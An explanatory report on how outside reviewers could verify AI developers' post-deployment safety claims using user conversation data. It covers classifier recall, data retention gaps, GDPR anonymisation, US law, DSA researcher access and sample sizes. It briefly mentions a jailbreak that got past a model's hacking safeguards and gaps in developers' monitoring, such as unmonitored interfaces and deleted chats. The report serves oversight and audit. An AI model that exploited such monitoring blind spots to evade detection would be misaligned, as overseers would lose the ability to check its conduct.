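# User privacy and outside reviewers' access to AI deployment data

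## Safety claims about released AI models and the records that could test them

AI developers continue to make claims about how their models behave and how people use them after release. They say that few people misuse the models, that safeguards stop most of those who try, that users in distress get careful answers, and that nothing disastrous has happened. These are post-deployment safety claims. The evidence for or against them is deployment data, the records that build up as people use a model, including conversations, automated safety scores, complaints and incident files. Developers hold almost all of this data, and much of it consists of private conversations that they can't simply hand over because of data-protection law and their own promises. A reviewer (an auditor, evaluator, regulator or academic group outside the developer) who wants to check a claim therefore needs a way to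 use the records without exposing the people in them.

A claim from June 2026 illustrates what checking involves. Anthropic had released its Claude Fable 5 model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way round them, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post announcing the model's return, that a new safety classifier blocks the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases". A safety classifier is an automated system, here a smaller AI model, that flags or blocks conversations that seem to break the developer's rules.

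An outside reviewer could check the figure without reading any user's conversations. The claim covers one known technique, so the reviewer could try it many times and count how often it is blocked. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers found them extraordinarily strong.

A casual reader, though, will probably conclude that the safeguards catch nearly everyone who tries to hack with Fable 5. That is a claim about recall, the share of all violating conversations that a classifier catches. A 99% success rate against one technique is weak evidence of high recall, because other attackers may use different techniques. Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

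A reviewer who sees only the conversations a classifier flagged cannot calculate its recall, the share of real violations it caught. Suppose 1,000 of the million conversations people hold with a model in a week break the rules on hacking. The classifier flags 5,900 conversations, of which 900 are real violations and 5,000 are false alarms, so its recall is 90%. If there were 9,900 violations and the classifier flagged the same 5,900 conversations, its recall would be about 9%, but the reviewer would see the same file.

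The difference lies in the other 994,100 conversations, and someone has to read a sample of them to find it. In the 90% case, roughly one in 10,000 is a miss, so the sample has to be large, and nearly everyone in it did nothing wrong. The records that matter most for testing safety claims show no sign of trouble, which makes privacy a persistent obstacle.

### Four kinds of claim

Testing a claim about how common misuse is requires a random sample of all usage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate the company's harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violating outputs per million. OpenAI extrapolated this figure from conversations with an earlier model. The estimate covers GPT-5.4 Thinking alone, before any other safeguard acts, and doesn't show how many users would receive a violating output. To check it,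 a reviewer would need the sampled conversations and the rule OpenAI used to judge them. Counts of banned accounts can't replace this sample because they rise when detection improves as well as when misuse increases.

Testing claims about *how much misuse the safeguards catch* requires both flagged and unflagged conversations, with the classifier's score for each. Most published figures rest on other data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports tests of the company's misuse monitor on a purpose-built set of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its own investigators, and synthetic examples. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating the share of misuse the monitor catches in live use, because it can't have the same mix of attempts as a week of real traffic, and somebody had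 already found the investigators' cases.

Outside testers face the same limit. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, sent Astra its own requests with safeguards on, and the model refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This is independent evidence about the safeguard, but it comes from SecureBio's requests rather than the public's.

Enforcement files also matter, because "caught" can mean several things. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, suspend it or ban it. But "caught" could also mean that a safeguard blocked one message and left the account alone, which may not be what a reader of the claim assumes.

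Testing claims about how a model treats vulnerable users requires records of whole conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI published an account of how ChatGPT handles psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. According to the Australian Psychological Society, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also claimed that its newest model gave compliant answers 91% of the time in tests on conversations about suicide, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

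Multiplying the two figures to estimate that 108,000 people a week got a bad answer works only if the test conversations resemble the real ones, and nobody can check that without looking at the real ones. DIGIT also reported that consulted experts put the model's drop in undesired answers about suicide at 52%, while OpenAI put it at 65%. The percentages may differ because they are based on different conversations, but an outsider can't tell without access to both sets.

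Scores and single messages are not enough to test whether a model recognizes risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes meant to help ChatGPT do this. In the hard cases that OpenAI built for Astra, typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Complaints also describe what happened to the person afterwards, which even a full transcript does not show.

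The last type of claim is that *no serious incident has occurred*. Anthropic wrote of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", a jailbreak being a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. That statement would be true even if nobody had looked. No number of clean files can prove that there was no incident, though a single incident file can refute it, so the useful record is the record of the search: what the company monitored, for how long, and what it couldn't see. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go against the user's wishes, but not in Chat Completions, one of the interfaces through which software developers reach the model, so an absence of alerts from that interface is not evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI says this gap exists because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

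### What the developer itself no longer has

The developer's own archive has many gaps. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's documentation for its API (the interface through which businesses build its models into their own software), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Product | Ordinary conversations | Deleted or temporary ones | What lasts longer |
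|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified and detached from the account; legal and security exceptions |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store content until deletion | Depends on the feature | Legal and safety exceptions |
| Claude, consumer plans | As long as "reasonably necessary", unless the user deletes them | Within 30 days of deletion | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their safety scores up to 7; feedback 5 years; de-identified training copies up to 5 years, if the user allows training |
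| Gemini, consumer accounts | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours for temporary chats | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years, even after the user deletes them |

Under Claude's retention periods, a safety score can last five years longer than its conversation, so a reviewer who arrives in the third year may be able to count the flags but not check whether they were right. A user who gets past the classifier and deletes the chat leaves no record after about a month, unless an exception applies, so the records that last longest are those that show the safeguard working.

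Records of business use also have gaps. Anthropic keeps flagged chats from its business products for the same two years, but Google lets a company's administrators decide how long to keep their staff's Gemini conversations. Thousands of people may use the API through one customer's account, and OpenAI can attribute behaviour to an individual only if the customer sends an identifier with each request.

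OpenAI offers approved API customers two options, Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring, that keep their prompts and responses out of its abuse logs. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised that its staff would not see this content even when an automated system flags it. Staff receive the alert's category and severity instead. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

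Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Regulated businesses objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that lets a customer store the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

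This benefits the customers, but it leaves part of the evidence with banks, hospitals and law firms, each of which would have to agree separately to let an outside reviewer in. The missing data is also not a random sample. For instance, an OpenAI customer that wants its data stored in Europe must first obtain one of the special retention arrangements, so European business traffic is probably underrepresented in the ordinary logs. Misuse does occur in the missing part. Anthropic lists stolen enterprise credentials among the abuses it has seen and calls them hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A developer's claim that misuse is rare "on our platform" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how much of the platform the developer can see.

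### What is in the conversations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances and 13% had discussed legal matters.

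Many chats also contain other people's private information. The businesses that Anthropic consulted worried about privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Google gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact. Google then processes the contact's data without the contact's agreement. Removing the user's name from that transcript does not protect the contact.

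Google already has human reviewers, some working for outside contractors, read some AI conversations, and it warns users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Tran and colleagues came close to testing whether people would mind less if the reader were a university researcher studying AI risks. Each participant judged 30 short scenarios in which the recipient of their chats, the purpose, the topic and the handling varied at random. Asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing personal details made sharing more acceptable, but who received the data, and why, had no detectable effect. These are stated opinions from one country, and a null result in a survey is only weak evidence of no effect, but the findings suggest that a reviewer's good intentions do little to make sharing more acceptable unless the data is also handled carefully.

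*Personal data* is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and EU data-protection law governs it. *Pseudonymised data* has codes in place of direct identifiers, but anyone who holds the additional information, such as the list matching codes to accounts, can still tell whose data it is. *Anonymous data* is data from which nobody could identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A transcript with the names removed may be pseudonymised or anonymous. If the user described a rare illness, a small town and a lawsuit, the transcript is probably not anonymous, even if the file is labelled that way.

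### Why the developer's own count is not enough

Developers now largely review their own usage records and publish the findings. This is a problem because the same company chooses the question, the sample and the definition of a violation, and then decides what to publish. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses "often answer the lab's questions" instead of those an outside researcher would ask. Some withholding is justified. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report and omits details that could help attackers, but readers can't tell whether it omits anything else.

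A developer can also publish a wrong number by honest mistake. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra document, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI found that mistake itself, but outsiders could not find a similar one in a figure computed from private conversations.

Developers have five main ways of letting a reviewer in:

- They can release aggregated summaries, which describe groups of similar conversations and give a count for each, as Anthropic did for three research institutions in 2026.
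- They can remove names and similar details from conversations and hand over the transcripts.
- They can let the reviewer read records in a secure environment, a controlled room or computer system from which the reviewer can't take the data away.
- They can run the reviewer's analysis on the data and return only the results.
- They can publish reports of misuse and incidents, in which case the reviewer works from cases that the developer chose.

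## What data-protection law lets a developer share with a reviewer

Suppose a pharmacist in a small Belgian town tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her lithium, that she can't sleep, and that her sister Anke has noticed. A university group in California is studying how the model treats people in her position, and it asks the developer for a random sample of chats that includes hers. Whether the developer may send it depends mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The GDPR allows a developer to share chat logs with outsiders if it meets all of the law's conditions.

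### One chat log and the GDPR

To share user data with a reviewer, the developer needs a *legal basis*, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows anyone to process personal data. Consent is the cleanest ground for the user but the least useful to the reviewer, because people who agree to share their chats are not a random sample. Someone planning a cyberattack, for example, is unlikely to agree. Legitimate interest is more promising. The developer or the reviewer must have a real interest (testing whether safeguards work should qualify), the sharing must be necessary to serve it, and the user's own interests must not outweigh it. Requests for whole transcripts are often hard to justify as necessary, because a regulator will ask whether counts would have been enough. Legal obligation is also a basis, but only where another law compels the sharing.

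The next constraint is *purpose limitation*, which bars a company that collects data for one purpose from reusing it for an incompatible one. The pharmacist typed her message to get an answer. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers adopt suitable safeguards, so a lot depends on whether a safety review is research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines in April 2026. They give six factors for deciding what counts as research and cover commercial as well as academic work (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*). A university group that designs a study and publishes the results has a good argument that its work is research, but an auditing firm that checks one number and signs a certificate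 probably has a weaker one, even if it reads the same transcripts.

*Data minimisation* means processing no more personal data than the purpose requires. A developer can still share a large sample if the purpose requires it, such as ten thousand ordinary conversations to measure recall. But it can't include email addresses and exact timestamps that nobody will use, or send text where a safety score would answer the question.

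The lithium detail is harder to share because it concerns health. The GDPR bans processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. Explicit consent is an exception, but it has the same sampling problem as before. Research is another, but only where EU or national law provides for it, so the rules may differ for Belgian and German users.

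The ban can also cover harmless data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft on 7 July, cite a ruling involving Meta under which a dataset that mixes sensitive and harmless data counts as entirely sensitive if nobody can process the parts separately. Tran and colleagues found that many people discuss their health with chatbots, so practically any random sample of chats will count as entirely sensitive unless someone sorts it first.

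A company that collects personal data must also give people *notice* of who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. It might try to avoid this duty by replacing names with codes and arguing that it shared no personal data, because the recipient can't identify anyone.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, made that argument. According to the legal journal eucrim, it had collected comments from people affected by the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and given coded versions to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters it would. The EU's privacy supervisor, the EDPS, found that this broke the duty to inform. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), agreed with the supervisor on the law in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). It held that the duty arises when the data is collected and depends on whether the data is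 personal for the organization collecting it, so it did not matter that Deloitte could not identify anyone.

*EDPS v SRB* concerned a separate regulation that binds EU institutions, but the GDPR has the same definition of personal data and the same relevant notice duties, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) points out. AI developers already face questions about these duties. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter removes personal information first, though OpenAI acknowledges on its page about the filter that it can miss unusual identifiers. Constantin argues that these measures don't settle the legal question, which is what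 OpenAI told users when it collected the chats. OpenAI didn't answer when asked where it had told them, but it pointed to a help page after publication.

A developer can easily meet the duty to inform users in advance by naming independent safety reviewers as a category of recipient in its privacy notice. Meeting it afterwards takes more work, because the new notice covers only later chats, and a developer that wants to share older ones may have to contact the people who wrote them.

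Finally, the group is in California, and the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe. American companies can receive the data by certifying under the Data Privacy Framework, but universities generally can't. The developer and the university would instead have to sign standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission and assess whether American law undermines them. This is routine legal work, but it takes months and gives a reluctant developer another reason to delay.

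### Anonymous to whom

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to anonymise what they share. Under the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, which draw on *EDPS v SRB*, the same file can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. Anonymity therefore doesn't depend only on how well someone removed the names, as people commonly think. For the data to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it needn't be zero.

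Little changes for the developer. It still has the original chats and the account list, so the coded copy remains personal data for the developer, which must still follow the rules on legal basis and notice, and probably those on transfers. Anonymising the chats also needs a legal basis, because it is itself a use of personal data. The reviewer is the one who benefits, and how much depends on who the reviewer works for.

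The EDPB illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the extracts are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency can't identify any customers. In the second, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts don't identify anyone by themselves, the institute decides what to study and how, and the data never goes back to the hospital. The extracts may therefore be anonymous for the institute, depending on whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

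Put an AI developer in the place of the retailer and the hospital:

| | Auditor working on the developer's instructions | Reviewer that sets its own questions and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ability to identify users counts | The developer's | The reviewer's own |
| Coded chats that the reviewer can't trace | Personal data | Possibly anonymous |
| The reviewer's role if the data is personal | Processor, bound by the developer's instructions | Controller, with its own legal basis and duties |
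| Developer must tell users about the recipient | Yes | Yes |

People usually want auditors to be independent so that their findings are credible. Under the draft, independence also changes the legal status of what the auditor receives, which can help or hurt the auditor. If the chats turn out to be identifiable, an independent auditor is legally responsible for them itself, while a hired auditor can rely on the developer's legal basis and needs only a contract. A developer that wants the least paperwork will therefore probably hire a reviewer and direct its work. That arrangement roughly describes OpenAI's contractors, but it is hardly outside scrutiny.

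The hospital example also requires that the data never go back to its source, which safety reviewers will find awkward. A reviewer who thinks the classifier misjudged a conversation will want to send it to the developer and ask why, but the developer can match the conversation to an account. Under the draft, if a recipient is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for the recipient as well. Reviewers who want to dispute individual cases should probably assume from the start that they hold personal data.

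The parties also can't solve this problem by promising not to re-identify anyone. The EDPB gives some weight to a legal ban on re-identification because it accepts that people mostly obey the law. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal ban and can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, since motives can change and accidents can happen.

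Whether shared data counts as anonymous can also depend on the developer's own security. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares data that nobody can trace to a person without the originals on its servers. The servers are out of date and thieves have broken into such systems before, so the shared data isn't anonymous to those thieves. The company decides to upgrade its security before testing again whether the data is anonymous.

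### Isolation, linkage and inference

The draft gives two ways to test a dataset. Under the *contextual approach*, the developer works out who might get hold of the data and what each of them could do with it. This follows the legal standard exactly, but it goes wrong if the developer overlooks somebody. Under the *simplified approach*, the developer asks whether anyone at all could identify a person. This is stricter than the law requires but easier to apply. A developer can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if the data fails that test.

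Both approaches use the same criteria. A dataset that meets all of them is anonymous, but one that fails any of them may still be anonymous and needs further analysis.

*No record isolation* requires that the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog. The more detail a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, and conversations contain a lot, so almost any chat longer than a few lines will fail this test. Transcripts therefore nearly always need the further analysis, though failing the test doesn't necessarily make a chat personal data.

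*No linkage* concerns whether someone could connect a record to other information about the same person. The EDPB gives the example of a table of diagnoses that lists each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knows those details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, can find the right entry. The research institute holding the table keeps it under strong security. It concludes that a leak might reach hackers or officials but is extremely unlikely to reach the patients' friends and family, who are the people who know enough to find an entry.

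The pharmacist's chat does worse on this test because it mentions her job, her town and her sister's first name. A reader could search the web for pharmacists in a small town and get a short list, without knowing beforehand that she is in the sample.

Data fails the *no inference* criterion if someone can deduce something from it that concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than general knowledge. The EDPB suggests producing the output twice, once from the full dataset and once with the person's record removed. If the inference works equally well both times, it doesn't come from that person's data. Without the pharmacist's chat, the dataset would still support the inference "Users who stop taking lithium often report poor sleep", but not "A pharmacist in this town has stopped taking lithium".

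Aggregates can fail this criterion too. Suppose a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five on one team earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if a developer gives a reviewer counts of similar chats for two groups that differ by one user, the reviewer can subtract to find that user's count.

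Under another rule in the draft, a whole dataset counts as personal data if even one person in it is identifiable, unless the identifiable part is kept separate. A developer that wants to share an anonymous dataset will therefore be inclined to drop the chats that are hardest to anonymize. Those are the long, detailed, intimate ones, which are also the best evidence of how a model treats people in distress. The reviewer then gets a sample that is no longer random, and may never learn how much was removed.

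The EDPB notes that AI agents will probably cut the time and cost of identifying people from anonymised data, and it advises anyone holding such data to retest periodically whether it is still anonymous. A transcript that was anonymous when the reviewer received it can later become personal data, with all the legal duties that apply to such data.

### The draft and the Omnibus

The EDPB took comments on its draft anonymisation guidelines until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014. It will still be regulators' reading of the law, which courts can reject, but its central idea comes from the Court of Justice and is unlikely to disappear. A commentator in *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the attention to context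 but finds the framework too burdensome. That criticism seems fair for chat logs, where a developer might have to repeat the analysis for each reviewer.

The law itself could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. One amendment would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't necessarily be personal data for everyone who holds it just because someone could use it to identify a person. Regulators objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

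On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, sided with the regulators and agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

The Commission's wording matters less for reviewers than the debate over it suggests. Under *EDPS v SRB*, coded data can already be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. The wording would not obviously have freed the developer from data-protection law, because the developer can always identify its own users.

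### Disclosure under US law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The law closest to a ban on sharing conversations is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids companies that provide communication services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages. The act has exceptions for consent, emergencies and disclosures a company must make to run its service, but none for research or audits.

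It's unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with email in mind, where a company carries messages between other people, but a ChatGPT user writes to the company's own system. If the company counts as the intended recipient, it can consent to disclosure itself, and the Act gives the user almost no protection. If it counts as a carrier, a reviewer may need the consent of everyone in the sample.

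The Act is less strict about records other than the content of messages. A company covered by it may give account details and similar records to anyone except a government body, which can generally receive them only with consent, in an emergency or through legal process. So a university could receive records that a government testing institute could not get without one of those grounds. A safety score is hard to place in either category because it isn't the message but reveals something about it.

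State laws add more conditions. California's privacy act largely exempts de-identified data if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it de-identified, publicly commits not to re-identify anyone, and binds recipients by contract to do the same. California requires the contract for this exemption, while the EDPB treats it as a supplement. The same transcripts could therefore count as de-identified under California law but as personal data under EU law.

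The federal health-privacy rules, known as HIPAA, bind healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. They would cover a hospital's use of a model on its patients' records, but not what a user tells a consumer chatbot about taking lithium. Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects some of the data that HIPAA doesn't. It requires a company to get consent before sharing consumer health data for anything beyond the service the user asked for, and it lets users sue.

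A company's own privacy promises also limit what it can share, because the Federal Trade Commission treats breaking them as a deceptive practice. In 2023 it ordered the online therapy service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for passing on health data that it had promised to keep private. A developer that tells users nobody outside the company will read their chats therefore creates a legal obstacle to sharing them with a reviewer, which it may otherwise have been free to do.

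### Laws that require access

Some European law instead requires companies to share data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers demand internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks and whether the company's countermeasures work. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect personal data, and a national regulator approves them rather than the company. A binding request also creates a legal obligation that the company can rely on to meet the first GDPR requirement.

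Article 40 now applies to at least one chatbot, or part of one. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. According to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and OpenAI did not contest the description.

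The scope of this access is disputed. Many conversations involve no web search, possibly including the pharmacist's. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. They still see a case that ChatGPT's chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The DSA covers risks to users' mental well-being, so a researcher could plausibly ask for data on how ChatGPT answers people in crisis. If OpenAI argues that those chats fall outside the search engine, a regulator or a court will have to decide.

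The DSA's other routes offer less. Unvetted researchers can get only the data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes nearly everything a safety claim depends on. The annual auditors do get inside access, but Olaizola Rosenblat observes that the companies choose them. The August decision covers only one chatbot, ChatGPT, so it gives nobody a right to Claude's records.

Under the EU AI Act, outside evaluators get more access to models than to users' conversations. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds monitoring after release and access for independent external evaluators. The evaluators get access to the model, including versions with few safeguards, and to its chains of thought. They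 can send it their own prompts, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra, but the code gives them no right to read what the public typed. The Act's rules on post-market monitoring apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and require the provider to collect data but don't require it to share that data with outsiders.

The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand information from developers and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It could probably ask how a company calculated a misuse rate, but the public might never see the answer.

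### What the law forbids and what companies decline to do

A developer that cites privacy when it refuses a reviewer access may be legally barred from sharing the data, or may prefer not to. Sending the pharmacist's raw transcript to California without notice, a legal basis or an exception for health data would violate the GDPR. Calling the file "anonymous" while she could still be identified would also violate it.

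Data-protection law doesn't stop a developer from publishing how it defines a violation, how it drew its sample, how many chats it excluded, or properly tested aggregate counts, so withholding these is a choice. A company that lets hundreds of contractors read chats to improve its product also can't credibly claim that the law forbids outsiders from reading any. It can fairly object that contractors follow its instructions and an independent reviewer wouldn't, but that objection is about losing control and at most partly about privacy.

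Companies have reasons besides privacy to be cautious about sharing data. Transcripts can reveal how to get past a safeguard. Litigants might also seek records prepared for a reviewer, and a US court has ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. Even the EU's Digital Services Act lets a company ask to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the company must propose another way to supply the data.

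Privacy advocates have good reasons to want the legal barriers to stay high. Users can't judge the reviewers, and neither can Anke, who never used the chatbot. Copies of the data can leak, and tools for identifying people keep improving. Exceptions also tend to grow. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the Council's Omnibus position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. noyb is objecting to loopholes for AI companies, not to safety reviews, but an exemption broad enough to cover every reviewer would also cover many others.

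The researchers answer that the conversations have already lost much of their privacy, since the developer holds them and its contractors read some of them. Keeping independent reviewers out protects users from one more reader but leaves the developer's account of their safety unchecked. The Omnibus strengthens this argument because, under the Council's text as Rudl describes it, companies with a legitimate interest could train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, subject to a right to object. It would be odd if a company could use the pharmacist's chat to build its next model but could not let someone check whether the last one had given her dangerous advice.

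The researchers have the stronger argument when the reviewer sees little data and keeps no copies. Their argument is much weaker for sending full transcripts to any group that asks, because a leaked conversation can't be made private again, even if the group meant well. The DSA's vetting procedure comes closest to satisfying both sides, because a regulator weighs each request and the researchers must show that they can keep the data safe. However, the procedure only helps if the law covers OpenAI's chats, and for most other chatbots the developer still decides whether to give access.

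## How many conversations a safety claim needs

Suppose the legal work is finished and a developer agrees to show a reviewer some of its users' conversations. The number the reviewer needs depends mostly on how rare violations are.

Users of a hypothetical chatbot have 100 million conversations a month. In 500 of them, somebody seriously breaks a rule, for example by getting help with a weapon. The safety classifier flags 475 of those 500, so its recall is 95%. The developer publishes that figure, and a reviewer wants to check it.

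The reviewer can check the 475 by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but the 25 misses are somewhere among the nearly 100 million that the classifier did not flag.

A developer could avoid the problem by reporting accuracy instead, but accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses most violations. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9995% accurate on the invented traffic. The DSA requires platforms that moderate content automatically to report accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a crude keyword filter for comments on news sites that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They argue that the law should be read as requiring recall and the share of flagged items that are real violations.

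### What a clean sample shows

The reviewer draws 250,000 unflagged conversations at random and reads them all, which would take one person about two years at a minute each. The sample is 1/400 of the traffic, so it contains 0.06 misses on average and has a 94% chance of containing none.

A clean sample, meaning one with no misses, puts an upper limit on the rate of misses but does not show that the rate is zero. If a share *r* of all conversations are misses, the chance that *n* random ones include none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%, since a clean sample would be even less likely at any higher rate. For small *r*, the limit is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

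Here the ceiling is 3 in 250,000, or 1,200 misses in 100 million conversations. At that ceiling, the classifier would have caught 475 of 1,675 violations, a recall of 28%. So after two years of reading, the reviewer can't tell an excellent classifier from one that misses most of what it should catch. A looser standard barely helps. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for counting rare records, sets its ceiling at the rate where a sample would still have a 10% chance of containing no misses. That would lower the ceiling to about 920 misses and raise the worst-case recall to 34%.

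To lower the ceiling to 25 misses, the reviewer would have to read 12 million conversations and find no misses. That would take a hundred years and would probably fail anyway. The classifier does miss 25 conversations, so a sample of 12 million would contain three of them on average, and would contain none only one time in 20. If the reviewer found three, the ceiling would be about 65 misses and the recall at least 88%, which is respectable but falls short of the published result.

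A reviewer has to read even more conversations to estimate the number of misses than to set an upper limit on it. Wei and colleagues calculate how large a random sample must be to estimate a rate to within 20% of its true value. The sample is 865 items when one in ten is a violation, about 9,500 when one in a hundred is, and about 96,000 when one in a thousand is. For a rate of 25 in 100 million, the same formula gives 384 million conversations, nearly four times the total. After a correction for sampling such a large share of the total, the reviewer would still have to read about 79 million.

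Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests, in which evaluators send a model harmful requests. If the model fails once in 100,000 requests on average, a test of 100,000 requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The invented misses are 40 times rarer than those failures. Kaur still treats clean results as evidence. When the suspected failure rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 requests is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. But readers often can't tell which case applies. In nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

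The ceiling also depends on how the reviewer draws the sample. A reviewer who picks accounts at random and reads every conversation in each one gets more context but learns less per conversation, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. Under the standard correction Kaur gives, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 between members reduce a sample's effective size to 29% of its nominal size. The 250,000 conversations would then be equivalent to roughly 74,000 independent ones, and the ceiling would be around 4,000 misses.

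A safety claim based on a log covers only the conversations in that log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tests whether investigators can count missing records of an AI agent's actions by comparing several incomplete logs. With a separate record of the end state, the method's interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With the two activity logs alone, it did so in 10 runs. A chat that a user has deleted, or that a business customer never let the developer store, probably leaves no such record.

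### Sampling by risk

With random sampling, reviewers spend nearly all of their time on ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes and homework. *Risk-weighted sampling* gives conversations with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this when counting violations. A violation that had a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts as ten, and one that had a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as a thousand. The estimate is unbiased even if the risk scores are poor, as long as every conversation had some chance of selection and the reviewer knows what that chance was.

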